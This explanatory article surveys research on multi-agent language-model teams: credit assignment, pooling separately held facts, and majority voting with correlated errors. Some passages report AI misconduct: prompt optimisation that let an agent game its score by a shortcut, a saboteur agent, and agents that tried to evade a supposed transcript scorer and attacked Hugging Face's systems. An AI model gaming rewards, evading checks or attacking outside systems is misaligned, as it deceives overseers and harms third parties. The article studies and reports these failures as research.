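A designer can reduce the problem by counting every agent's costs in the group's score. If each agent received the average of the two payoffs, a lone query would give both agents 0.20, and querying would be worthwhile when p was above 0.3. "Both local" would remain an equilibrium. Holmström showed that when effort is hidden, a firm generally can't get efficient effort just by dividing its earnings differently. Designers of software agents have more freedom, because they can often see effort in the logs and training rewards don't have to sum to a fixed total. If both agents choose the new file format, the program is worth 10 and each agent's difference reward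 is also 10, so the rewards total 20.

#### What the models did

Malenfant tested 14 open-weight models and four frontier models with a query cost of 0.10. The table shows the four frontier models, two of the open-weight ones and a program that made random valid choices.

| Model | Queried | Both agents chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 77.8% |
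| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.1% | 22.2% |
| Fable 5 | 26.7% | 0% |
| OLMo3.1-32B | 59.0% | 27.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.8% | 0% |
| Random choices | 55.8% | 11.7% |

OLMo3.1-32B had the highest success rate of the open-weight models. Many models did worse than random choice because the unsafe option always looked most valuable, so an unwarned agent that took the obvious option was always wrong. Unwillingness to pay for queries was one problem, but there were others. Gemma-2-2B queried often but rarely passed on what it learned, and more than half of the answers from Muse and Fable were not in the required format.

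In another experiment, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour so that a query always led to success, then varied the agent's share of the team reward. A query raised the agent's own payoff only when its share was above 0.35 plus the query cost. Sol never queried just below that threshold and always queried just above it. Fable queried in 97.9% of the decisions where it would lower its own payoff, and Opus did so in 46.3%. All three models could identify which action had the higher payoff, so they differed in how they acted on that knowledge. A mistake in the payoffs will probably directly affect how a model like Sol behaves.

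The same difficulty can appear in training. In a toy experiment in *MAPoRL* (2025), an agent learned to avoid collaborating when it trained with a fixed partner that collaborated 50% to 70% of the time. Agents that learned together collaborated much more often, which suggests training team members jointly.

#### Rewarding the result without the effort

To improve the team's results, Malenfant also used GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts to raise a score. Muse's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompts had it treat the option that looked most valuable as unsafe and take the next best. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant made an option's safety unrelated to its apparent value, and to 0% when the least valuable option was always the unsafe one.

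A method called CREDIT avoided this. It tests each prompt on sets of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, and replays each case without the query. A query earns credit only if it improves on the best replay in every version of the case. With prompts from CREDIT, Muse queried and succeeded every time under all three arrangements. The varied cases may explain much of this improvement, since they would have penalised the shortcut even without the replays. A designer who wants agents to check things should at least make sure that guessing can't earn as much reward as checking.

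### Estimating the counterfactual

In the packing problem, the designer can easily work out the score without one agent by leaving out one item and counting the bins again. In most groups, the designer would have to run the task again without that agent. Thirty agents would need thirty extra runs, or several times that many to average out chance. With robots, the designer can't return to an earlier moment and rerun the task from there.

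Researchers therefore trained a central critic to predict the score instead. COMA (2018) uses one to compare the predicted score for an agent's action with the average over all the actions it could have taken, while holding the other agents' actions fixed. This is a difference reward with an average in place of the default action. QMIX (2018) gives each agent its own value estimate and combines the estimates into a prediction of the group's score. The prediction never falls when an individual estimate rises, so each agent can choose the action with its highest estimate and the group will still maximise the prediction. This approach, called value factorisation, works poorly when an agent's best action depends on what its partner does, as in the climbing game.

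These methods aren't always necessary. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which, on tests based on the video game StarCraft, agents trained on the team reward alone did as well as agents trained with these methods.

#### Replacing one message and running the rest again

A language model's action may be a whole message, so nobody can list all the alternatives. But a designer can often restore a conversation to an earlier point. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use this in a method called C3:

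1. Restore the record of everything the agents wrote before a given message.
2. Sample several alternative messages from the same agent.
3. Let the rest of the team finish the task several times after each one.
4. Credit each message with its average final score minus the average for the alternatives.

The estimates are unbiased as long as the record contains everything that affects what happens next. That condition fails if an agent has changed an outside database that the designer can't restore.

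Replacing a message has an advantage over deleting it, because an empty message gives the next agent an input it would rarely see in practice, which shifts the final score. The shift is the same for every alternative at that point, so it doesn't change their ranking, just as the choice of default action doesn't change the ranking of actions under a difference reward. But the shift varies from one point to another, so it can make one agent look more useful than another when it isn't.

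To test C3, the researchers trained pairs of agents running on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to solve mathematics problems. One agent wrote a plan and the other wrote the solution. For each problem, C3 used two plans with four solutions each, while the two competing methods, MAPPO and MAGRPO, used eight complete runs. MAPPO trains a critic. MAGRPO compares each run's score with those of other runs on the same problem and gives every message in the run the same credit.

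| Training method | MATH500, a set of harder problems | GSM8K, a set of easier problems |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (critic) | 69.3% | 92.9% |
| MAGRPO (same credit for every message) | 74.5% | 93.4% |
| C3 (credit for each message) | 82.8% | 93.4% |

These averages over five training runs come from a test that limited answers to 512 tokens, and the large lead on MATH500 may depend on that short limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and only one training run per method, C3 raised the average over four benchmarks by 2.3 points and MAPPO raised it by 1.2. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO because it reused plans instead of writing a new one for every solution.

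On the two-agent task, C3's rankings of alternative messages had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings from a more thorough set of reruns, compared with only 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. Two equally thorough sets of reruns had a correlation of 0.73 with each other.

A message's contribution is harder to measure in a longer chain. Chen, Sun and colleagues split the reruns for each group of messages in half and checked whether the two halves ranked the messages the same way. For the first message, the correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The random error roughly doubled between two agents and ten, but the correlation fell mainly because the first message made much less difference to the final score. Longer chains also need more runs. Testing four alternatives for each of ten messages, with four continuations per alternative, takes 160 partial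 runs for one problem. A designer with a long chain would do better to use those runs on the few messages that matter most.

### Rewarding a message for what teammates learn

Instead of waiting for the final result, a designer can reward an agent for what its message adds to its teammates' knowledge. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, do this with a method called CoSIR. Each agent sees part of a table that rates four options on five attributes, and the team must find the option with the highest total. Because the table is so simple, a program can calculate the probability Pᵢ that agent i should give to the correct option, based on everything it has seen or heard. The team's surprisal is

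Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ Pᵢ

A message's value is the amount by which it lowers Φ. If a rating raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, it is worth 2 bits. Repeating a rating that everyone already knows is worth nothing. Agents lose reward for inventing ratings, even ones that happen to help, and gain reward for requesting a useful rating from a teammate who has it. They also earn separate rewards for using what they hear in their own choices and sums.

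Chen, Lin and colleagues compared CoSIR with the same training procedure using only the team's final result as the reward, testing both on seven unfamiliar collaboration tasks. The table shows the average gain per task over the untrained model, in percentage points.

| Model | Final result only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.4 | 4.0 |

The more detailed rewards worked better, but the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered, because CoSIR also rewards requests, choices and arithmetic. The share of conversations in which an agent ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%, while the share in which an agent withheld information hardly changed. The method also needs a task in which a program has access to all the relevant facts. A designer could train agents on such a task and then use them on real tasks, where nobody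 can calculate Φ.

### Giving every agent the same reward

Zarov and colleagues, by contrast, did not try to estimate individual contributions. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to run organisations in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists and works with them through a message board. Every agent ran on the same model, and every token the agents wrote received the same credit, based on how the organisation's score compared with other runs of the same task. The only individual signals were small penalties for faulty tool calls. A time limit gave the agents an incentive to work in parallel.

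Over 200 training steps, the average score of single agents and organisations of different sizes on 16 unfamiliar benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. After training, organisations with up to eight specialists scored 3.6 points higher on average than a single agent. The same set-up lowered the scores of two other models that had not had this training. The organisations also developed a division of labour without rewards for specific roles. In software projects, lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11% of hires.

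Much of the organisations' advantage came from using more tokens. A single agent that had to write as many tokens as an organisation achieved about four fifths of the gain. Eight agents that worked independently, with another copy choosing the best answer, averaged less than a point below the organisation. Speed was the clearer benefit, as organisations took about a third as long as that single agent and just over half as long as the independent agents, by an estimate that ignores delays from busy servers.

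This experiment shows that agents can learn from a shared reward even in groups of nine, but Zarov and colleagues didn't train the same organisations with individual credit, which might have worked better. They used large batches of runs to average out the noise, and they doubt that the method alone will scale to hundreds of agents. They favoured tasks with partial scores, such as the proportion of tests a program passes, which give agents more to learn from than a single success or failure at the end. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a comparison in which MAGRPO did about as well as critics on short tasks with frequent rewards, but much worse than a central critic on long tasks with rare rewards.

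Whether individual credit helps may also depend on the kind of result the group needs. *COSAC* (2026) tested four small agents that answered ten science questions in sequence. When the reward required the agents to agree on the correct answer, training with individual credit reached a final reward of 0.910, compared with 0.838 for shared credit. When the reward depended on how many agents were individually correct, shared credit did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

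Training on a shared reward didn't make the agents in Avalon-M1 more willing to rely on one another in new situations. Zarov and colleagues had eight copies play a stag hunt. Players who choose "stag" do well if at least six choose it, while those who choose "hare" get a smaller, guaranteed payoff. During training, the share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%. The agents didn't become more selfish in their reasoning, but they mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often.

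## Bringing together information that agents hold separately

CoSIR relies on a program that can determine what information each agent's teammates are missing, which the agents themselves usually can't do. An agent that shares the group's objective may still omit a fact that would have changed the decision, because it can't tell that the others lack it.

### A choice that every agent gets wrong

Suppose four agents have to choose between supplier A and supplier B. Eight facts bear on the choice, and all of them matter equally.

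| | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
| Known to all four agents | 3 | 1 |
| Known to one agent only | 0 | 4 (one per agent) |
| What each agent sees | 3 | 2 |
| All the facts together | 3 | 5 |

Each agent in a group can be right to prefer option A given what it knows, even though all the facts together favour option B. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. The facts that every agent holds favour the wrong option, and the facts that agents hold separately reveal the right one.

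Combining the agents' opinions doesn't help, since all four would vote for A. Adding up their counts also favors A, by 12 to 8, because the sum includes every shared fact four times. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a similar example in which three people judge a suspect and reach the wrong verdict even when each vote is weighted by the voter's confidence. The agents have to exchange the facts themselves. Once they have disclosed any three of the four separate facts, every agent knows at least four facts for B and switches its choice from A to B.

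Discussion may well end before that. Suppose each agent mentions each fact it knows with probability q. A fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁴, and a fact that only one knows comes up with probability q. If q is 0.3, these probabilities are 76% and 30%. On average, the agents then mention 2.3 facts for A and 2.0 for B, so the discussion favours A even though no agent is biased. With eight agents, a fact that all of them know would come up 94% of the time, and a fact that only one agent knows would still come up 30% of the time.

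Agents make this worse when they argue for the option they currently prefer, because the facts that each of them holds alone all count against it. When the first two speakers both favour A, the other two take their agreement as confirmation.

### Groups of people

In the original experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student body president. Each candidate had four bad points, but Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member read everything, 83% of groups chose A. In the other groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of A's good ones. The members of each group still had the full profiles between them, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

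The researchers had warned all the students that their fellow members might have information they lacked, so a general warning isn't enough. Discussion also tended to strengthen members' first impressions. In groups whose information consistently favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% of members before discussion to 75% afterwards. Members then remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had known from the start.

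Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if their members disagreed at first, so they gave some groups information that split support between B and C. Only 12% of those groups chose A, compared with 24% of the groups that leaned towards B, though the difference could be due to chance. All seven groups that chose A had at least two members who already preferred it.

Later experiments mostly had similar results. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu and colleagues (2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. Larger groups tended to talk longer and spend more of that time on shared facts.

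### Groups of language models

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a benchmark of 65 hidden profiles called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents have to choose where to evacuate people: West City across a bridge, East Town through a tunnel, or North Hill. The shared facts make North Hill look worst. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

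- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. This is harder than choosing a supplier, because a high river or a truck on the road looks unimportant on its own. An agent that tries to mention only what matters could reasonably leave its fact out.

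Averaged over 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best group result was 67.1%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with stronger individual reasoning did not reliably form better groups. Li, Naito and Shirado also gave three of the tasks to groups of people, whose accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. On the same tasks, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when GPT-4.1 had all the facts.

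These figures don't show how often real groups fail. A language model wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that agents nearly always solved when given all the facts and nearly always failed when given only their own share. Of 200 candidate tasks, 57 passed. In ordinary work, the shared facts will often point to the right answer.

Adding agents seemed to make discussion less helpful. It raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than 1 point in groups of seven. But the larger groups worked on different tasks, with only five for each size, and groups of six did better than groups of five. Longer discussions didn't help much either. GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds and worse with 20, though that drop may be due to chance.

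Anthropic ran a similar test in August 2026 with newer models. Groups of four discussed a choice between two options, such as a hiring or investment decision, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. The Mythos 5 result suggests that better models may remove much of the problem, although its groups still did worse than single agents with all the facts.

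### When agents know that each has half

In the hidden-profile tests on language models, a group can fail because no agent suspects that the others know something different. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ruled out this cause by telling two agents that each had a different half of a puzzle. The agents could then exchange messages. The 32 puzzles include mazes, networks and timetables, and a single agent with both halves can usually solve them.

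For two copies of one model, they define the collaboration tax as

tax = average score of one agent with the whole puzzle − average score of the pair

This is the gap between runs (a) and (d) from earlier, except that the budgets differ. The single agent could revise its answer once, while the pair could exchange up to 50 messages. When the two agents are different models, the first term is the score of the model that does better alone.

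Sun and colleagues prove two propositions about the tax. The first is that the tax can't be negative if the single agent makes the best possible use of the whole puzzle, because an agent holding both halves could work out any answer that a pair reaches from them. Real models don't make the best possible use of what they have, and on one family of puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the single agent. The second proposition is that the tax is positive exactly when the pair scores less than its better member would alone with the whole puzzle. Game theorists call this a failure of max-superadditivity, but the proposition follows directly from the definition of the tax and adds little beyond the name.

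All 11 models paid the highest tax on spatial puzzles such as mazes, and the weakest models lost about half of their success overall. After reading descriptions of failed conversations, the researchers identified four stages at which a pair can go wrong:

- **Grounding.** Every claim should come from something one of the agents can see. In a street-map puzzle, one agent mixed up rows and columns and announced walls that didn't exist. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls.
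- **Querying.** At least one agent should ask the other for a specific fact. Two agents with a logic puzzle took turns announcing clues for seven messages, never asked for one, and got 1 of 12 answers right.
- **Integration.** The agents should write down what they know together before deciding. In one maze, they agreed on the first move and stopped, with no combined map.
- **Re-derivation.** The agent that receives an answer should work through it again. In another maze, one agent proposed a route and ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner had no chance to check it.

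Two thirds of the failed conversations went wrong at two or more of these stages, and 13% at none, so the list is incomplete. To test whether the stages matter, Sun and colleagues added an instruction for each one to the prompt. Together, the four instructions closed about 38% of the gap. Removing only the instruction to re-derive reduced this to 10%, and removing only the one to ask questions reduced it to 18%. Removing the instruction to integrate made almost no difference. The best set of instructions also varied with the kind of puzzle.

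Lists of plain facts seem much easier to combine than two halves of a map. Agents that each hold half of a map may number the rows differently or start from different corners, so they can misunderstand each other even if they send everything they see.

### The Flag Game

Information can also spread through a group without settling the question. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) describes a test of this by researchers at NTT Research and Harvard. Each agent sees a small, randomly chosen piece of a country's flag, and the group has to work out which country it is. In the main version, the program repeatedly picks a random speaker and a random listener. The speaker names a country, sometimes with a reason, and the listener remembers the last eight messages it heard.

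In groups of only GPT-4o agents, the share of agents that ended with the right country rose with group size up to 16 agents and then fell. Small groups often agreed on a wrong country, while large groups did so less often but increasingly split into two camps. In one game with the French flag, a group of 4 lacked the evidence to identify it, all the agents in a group of 16 settled on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru.

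Some pieces of evidence identify the true country, some point firmly to a rival, and many are ambiguous. If a random piece identifies the true country with probability a, the chance that at least one of N agents gets such a piece is 1 − (1 − a)ᴺ. The same formula applies to the rival, with the rival's probability in place of a. The table uses invented probabilities of 0.20 for the true country and 0.05 for the rival.

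| Agents | Someone can identify the true country | Someone has firm evidence for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 19% |
| 16 | 97% | 56% |
| 64 | Almost 100% | 96% |

In the theory, agents with firm evidence keep their view, and the rest copy what they hear. A middle-sized group often contains agents who know the correct answer and none who firmly believe the rival answer, so the correct answer spreads. A large group usually contains both kinds of agent, and neither can persuade the other.

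This accounts for the splits better than for the fall in accuracy. If undecided agents copy without bias, the theory predicts that the average share with the right answer keeps rising with group size. It predicts a fall only if undecided agents lean towards the rival, but Pavlova and Tanaka assume they lean towards the right answer when mapping which outcomes are most common.

Engelland (2026), in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, reports another explanation from an interview with the researchers, who had expected accuracy to level off. In this explanation, agents in a large group hear mostly from those who already agree with them. That doesn't fit the published rules, which pair speakers and listeners at random. A simpler contributing cause is that eight messages cover most of a small group but very little of a group of 64.

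The agents in this game do speak up, but they mostly share conclusions rather than evidence. An agent that hears "Peru" five times can't tell whether five agents saw convincing evidence or one did and four copied it. Good evidence also helped less in larger groups. When the researchers gave one eighth of the agents an informative piece of the flag, accuracy rose by 40 points in groups of 8 but by only about 17 in groups of 128.

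### Why nobody can compute the best plan

Two results from control theory and computer science show why it is hard in general to calculate in advance what each agent should do and say.

#### Actions that carry messages

In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen described a problem with just two steps. A random number x₀ has mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first agent sees it exactly and adds u₁, giving x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The second agent sees x₁ only through random noise with standard deviation 1, and adds u₂, giving x₂ = x₁ + u₂. Both agents want to minimise the average of

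0.04u₁² + x₂²

They want the final number to be near zero, but changing it is costly for the first agent and free for the second.

A linear rule has the first agent remove a fixed fraction of x₀. The best linear rules give a loss of 0.96. The first agent either removes about 96% of x₀ and incurs the penalty for doing so, or removes about 4% and leaves the rest to a partner that sees it only through noise.

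Now suppose the first agent moves the number to +5 or −5, whichever is nearer, at a cost of about 0.40. Despite the noise, the second agent can almost always tell which of the two it is, and it brings the number to zero by subtracting or adding 5. The total cost is still about 0.40, less than half that of the best linear rule. The first agent's action also works as a message, much as Bob learned about the trampoline from Alice's jump in the game that Hayler and colleagues tested.

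Researchers have since found better rules, which look roughly like staircases with sloping steps (*Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem*, 2016). *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) cites one with a cost of about 0.167. But nobody has a formula for the best rule, even for a problem with two stages, according to Zhu and Başar's *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (2026).

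If the second agent also knew x₀, the first could do nothing, the second could subtract x₀, and the cost would be zero. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from the agents holding separate information. A perfect message would remove it, but a limited one might not. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) reports that for any channel of finite capacity, there are cases where rules that signal through actions beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor.

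#### Too many plans to search

The general model of a team with separate observations is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and chooses an action. Together, the actions change the state of the world and produce one reward for the whole team. A plan specifies what each agent does after every sequence of observations it might receive.

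The number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of steps. With two possible observations and two actions, an agent that acts five times has to be ready for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations, so it has 2³¹ possible plans, or about 2 billion. Two such agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs of plans. One more step raises this to about 8.5 × 10³⁷.

A single agent also has many possible plans, but it can summarize its history as one estimate of the state of the world. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that this shortcut isn't generally available to a team. Each agent's best action also depends on what the others have seen and what they will do as a result.

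*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that finding the best plan for a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete with two or more agents, when the problem is posed as deciding whether a plan can reach a given reward. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, whether or not P equals NP.

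Finding the best joint plan can be hard even when each player moves only once. Chu and Halpern (2018), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy*, turn a standard logic puzzle into a game for two players with the same payoff. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true" and asks whether some choice of values satisfies all of them. In the game, chance picks a clause and one of its three parts. The first player sees only the variable in that part and calls it true or false. The second player sees only the clause and picks a part. They win 3 if the second player picks the same part as chance and the first player's value makes it true. They can average 1 only if the first player's plan satisfies every clause, so a method that always found the best joint plan quickly would also solve the puzzle quickly.

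These results concern the worst case, so they don't imply that a particular team's problem is hard or that a group can't find a good plan. Chu and Halpern note that finding the best plan for their game is easy if both players can see everything, and people often solve practical cases of NP-complete problems. Some kinds of team problem are also easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) describes one that a computer can solve in polynomial time. In it, the agents don't affect each other's progress or observations, they share a single goal state, and every action reduces the reward by the same amount.

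Complexity also cannot explain why groups fail at hidden profiles, because once the facts are in one place, choosing the supplier only requires counting to five. The theory is still a reason to pool the facts, since the group then faces a single agent's problem instead of a team's.

### Comparing the remedies

Li, Naito and Shirado compared several ways of doing this on 18 of their tasks. The table shows how often groups of four chose correctly.

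| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent posts all its facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The improvements probably look larger here than they would on the full benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark with ordinary discussion, far above the 17.3% in the table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

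The best-supported method is to collect all the facts before any agent gives an opinion. This worked when a program added each agent's full list of facts to its first message. Prompting agents to share their facts was less reliable. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised accuracy from 23.3% to only 46.7%, and telling them that their information differed raised it to 36.7%. When a program can copy the facts into the discussion, designers should use one rather than rely on the agents to share them.

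How much a shared record helps depends on what it contains. The summarising agent could record only what the others had already mentioned, which may be why it helped GPT-4.1 very little. In the last row of the table, the discussion itself becomes a complete shared record.

Posting everything is practical with a dozen short facts but not when each agent has read a thousand pages. The arrangement in the third row suits that case better. For two rounds, each agent gives one or two facts that bear on the decision and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarise the evidence and vote. Of these experiments, this one came closest to asking agents for facts that nobody else has. An agent can't tell at the start which of its facts those are, but by the second round it can compare its own facts with what the others have posted.

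Appointing a dissenter is much less dependable. Instructing one agent to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6% on the same three tasks. A dissenter can stop a group from agreeing too early, but it may not know the missing facts.

The simplest solution is to give one agent all the information. Single agents with all the facts did far better than ordinary groups in both hidden-profile tests, so a designer should have a good reason for dividing material that one agent could read. The agent needs the evidence itself, rather than other agents' reports of it. In the Flag Game, some groups of eight had a manager that read every agent's report but saw no part of the flag. Managers running on GPT-5.4 were right 57% of the time, and those on GPT-4o about 48%.

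### Trusting a false report

An agent that readily accepts what others tell it will do well with a hidden profile but is easier to mislead. Anthropic tested this with a listener that had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, relying entirely on reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the listener had no warning that any of them might. The scouts saw overlapping parts of the world, so false reports eventually contradicted true ones. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

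Anthropic notes that making agents uniformly more trusting or more sceptical would fix one failure by worsening the other. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can learn, to some extent, when to trust other agents. Some other models have trouble even when their own evidence is enough to identify the answer. Pavlova and Tanaka gave agents a piece of a flag that fitted only one country, then filled their memories with messages naming another. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 kept to the country that fitted the piece, but Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly switched to the one in the messages.

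Seeking consensus gives groups some protection against sabotage. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage, but the same habit of compromise kept teams from giving enough weight to a known expert.

Agents can spread false information without lying. Pavlova and Tanaka describe an incident in July 2026 in which a large group of OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few agents had read a paper about the test they were taking and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify certain solutions. This belief spread through a message board, and the effort to evade the nonexistent check helped motivate the attack.

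Agents can catch errors by comparing overlapping reports, but the most important facts in a hidden profile are those that only one agent has. If one agent reports that a dam is about to release water, the others can't compare this with anything they know, though they may be able to open the notice that the agent read. A shared record is safer if agents give the source of each entry and say whether they observed the fact or inferred it. On the message board, such a label would have shown that the rule about transcripts was only a guess based on a paper.

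## Combining several judgments into one decision

Agents that have pooled all their facts can still draw different conclusions from them. The group then needs a rule for combining their answers into one, usually a majority vote.

### What a majority vote can add

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

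10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.84

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and errs independently, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Majority voting makes a group less accurate than a single voter when each voter is right less than half the time. For example, if five independent agents are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 32% of the time.

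Majority voting improves accuracy much less when agents make the same errors. Suppose five agents are each right 70% of the time, but on half the questions they all give the same answer, perhaps because they learned the same claim from the same source. The majority is then right 70% of the time on those questions and 84% on the others, where the agents err independently, or 77% overall. Adding agents can't raise this above 85%, because accuracy on the questions where they all give the same answer stays at 70%.

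A simple formula gives a feel for the loss. If the errors of any two agents have correlation γ, then n agents are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones, in the sense that the share of correct votes varies by the same amount. As n grows, this approaches 1/γ. *Odds Law* gives the example of a thousand-member committee (*Odds Law*, 2026) with a correlation of 0.1, which is worth about ten independent voters. In the copying example γ is 0.5, so no number of agents is worth more than two. The formula doesn't convert directly into accuracy, though. Two independent agents that settle ties with a coin toss are right 70% of the time, while a very large group in the copying example reaches 85%.

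### How far models' errors coincide

Different language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

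*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how this affects a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by the formula above the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the majority scored 77.7% and the best model 84.2%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

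Some of those shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent voters.

The pattern holds for other kinds of judgment. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 2026) between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve claims, solutions and programs. They assume that each vote depends on a hidden score with a part common to all the voters, and estimate the correlation ρ between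 the scores. If each voter is right with probability p, an unlimited number of voters still errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For open-weight models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. With p at 0.7, the limit is then 75% accuracy. Repeated samples from one model had a median ρ of 1.00, and a vote among three of them improved almost nothing.

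Voting can still work when the voters make different errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three classifiers to sort speakers at council meetings. All three ran on the same model but received the material in different forms, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of them alone. A designer with one good model may gain more from varying what each copy reads than from adding a different model.

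Several papers estimate what better combination could achieve by reporting how often at least one agent is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, the best model scored 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. But this last measure can be high even when agents know nothing. On questions with four options, 15 agents guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

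### Consistent members, inconsistent group

A vote can also fail even when no agent is badly informed. For example, three agents must decide whether to release a program, and should release it only if it is both correct (p) and secure (q).

| | p: correct | q: secure | p and q: release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

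A majority can accept p, accept q and reject "p and q" even when each agent's judgments are consistent. This is called the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can always return a consistent result if it accepts any consistent set of judgments from each agent, treats all agents alike, and decides every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone.

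The group has to drop at least one requirement, and usually it drops the equal treatment of propositions. It can vote on p and q and derive the decision from the results, which releases the program, or vote on the release directly, which blocks it. These rules lead to different mistakes. Suppose each agent is right about each part with probability 0.7, independently. The table shows how often three agents make the right decision under each rule.

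| The program is | Vote on each part | Vote on release |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and secure | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of the two | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the parts releases more good programs and more bad ones. The better rule therefore depends on how common good programs are and how much harm a bad release does. The designer should choose the rule before the agents vote, because otherwise whoever writes up the result can pick the rule that gives the decision they want.

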